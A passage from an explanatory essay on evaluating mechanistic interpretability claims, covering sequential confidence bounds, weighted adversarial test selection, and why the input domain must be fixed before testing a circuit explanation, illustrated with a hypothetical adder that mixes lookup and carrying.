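*b*ₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2*n*) and δₙ = 6δ/(π²*n*²).

The values δₙ add up to δ, so the method divides the permitted chance of error among every point at which the results might be checked. With δ = 0.05, the interval after 5,000 tests is ±0.046, compared with ±0.019 if the number of tests is fixed beforehand. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary and needs far fewer runs when they vary little. For a circuit of 13 heads in GPT-2 small, this version needed 102 runs instead of 1,875 to establish that the circuit restores at least 90% of the behaviour.

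Researchers can also look for failures without distorting the average. They draw a share 1 − α of the tests from the distribution they declared, Π, and the rest from a distribution *q* that may depend on earlier results. Each test *I* then gets the weight

Π(*I*) / [(1 − α)Π(*I*) + α*q*(*I*)].

With the hybrid machine, a tester could use small sums in half the tests, then weight the results so that small sums count only in proportion to their real share of inputs.

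In Asiaee's trials, choosing tests based on earlier failures did not reduce the number needed. Showing that a score of about 0.92 was above 0.90 took a median of 3,800 tests with this method and 1,217 with random selection. Showing that a poor score was below 0.70 took 118 and 88, respectively. Targeting failures helps find more of them, but random tests seem at least as good for establishing the average.

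Asiaee acknowledges that none of this helps to choose the distribution of test inputs. For the hybrid machine, the method could certify two correct intervals for the swapping score, one near 0.98 on sums up to 999 and one near 0 on sums up to 99.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to state the input domain before the test, together with any rule for leaving inputs out. This prevents researchers from quietly narrowing the domain when an explanation fails. They can still drop prompts the model gets wrong, but they should say how many they dropped and report the score with and without them.

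Scores for separate regions would expose the hybrid machine, because its swapping score is 100% between large sums and 0% everywhere else. But separate scores require many more tests. Measuring one score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 swaps, by the standard bound for a fixed sample. Ten regions give 100 combinations of base and source, so a full table would take about 74,000 swaps. If researchers draw the regions after seeing the results, they also need to check those regions on new inputs.

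Reporting the worst case as well as the average reveals rare failures, but the search for the worst input may miss it. A circuit can also differ greatly from the full model on an input and still give the same top answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) lists the inputs on which circuits differ most from the full model. One of the ten worst for a task about dates is "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", yet the circuit and the model both rank 95 as the most likely continuation.

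It also helps to let someone who believes the rival hypothesis choose some of the inputs. Someone who suspected that the hybrid machine used a table would try small pairs missing from training, while someone who suspected that it carried would try long numbers. This requires a second researcher with a specific rival hypothesis in mind, and inputs chosen this way can't be used to estimate how common failures are in ordinary use. The researchers also need to run some random tests, in case they are both wrong in the same way.

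### Whether "the algorithm" means anything without a domain

An algorithm is always defined for a particular set of inputs, so the hybrid machine can have one for large sums and a table for small ones. Over all sums, it follows a procedure that checks the size of the numbers and then either looks up the answer or carries. That procedure takes about 72,500 bits to describe, far more than the carrying machine's, but its length hardly grows with the range of sums. Whether the machine "runs the algorithm" has no definite answer unless the inputs are specified.

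The machine looks up 47 + 38 whichever other sums the tester includes, so the answer is still not a matter of taste. The domain affects only how far one can generalise from such facts.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that use the same circuit. This definition could help predict where changing the circuit will have the intended effect. But using that set to test an explanation would be circular, because the explanation could hardly fail on inputs that were selected because they fit it.

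Researchers therefore have to choose the domain independently of the test results, for example from the inputs people will give the network or by a short rule written down beforehand. A claim that a network can add whole numbers has to cover long numbers and carries that pass through many digits. A claim about numbers below 100 is much weaker, but researchers can check all 10,000 pairs.
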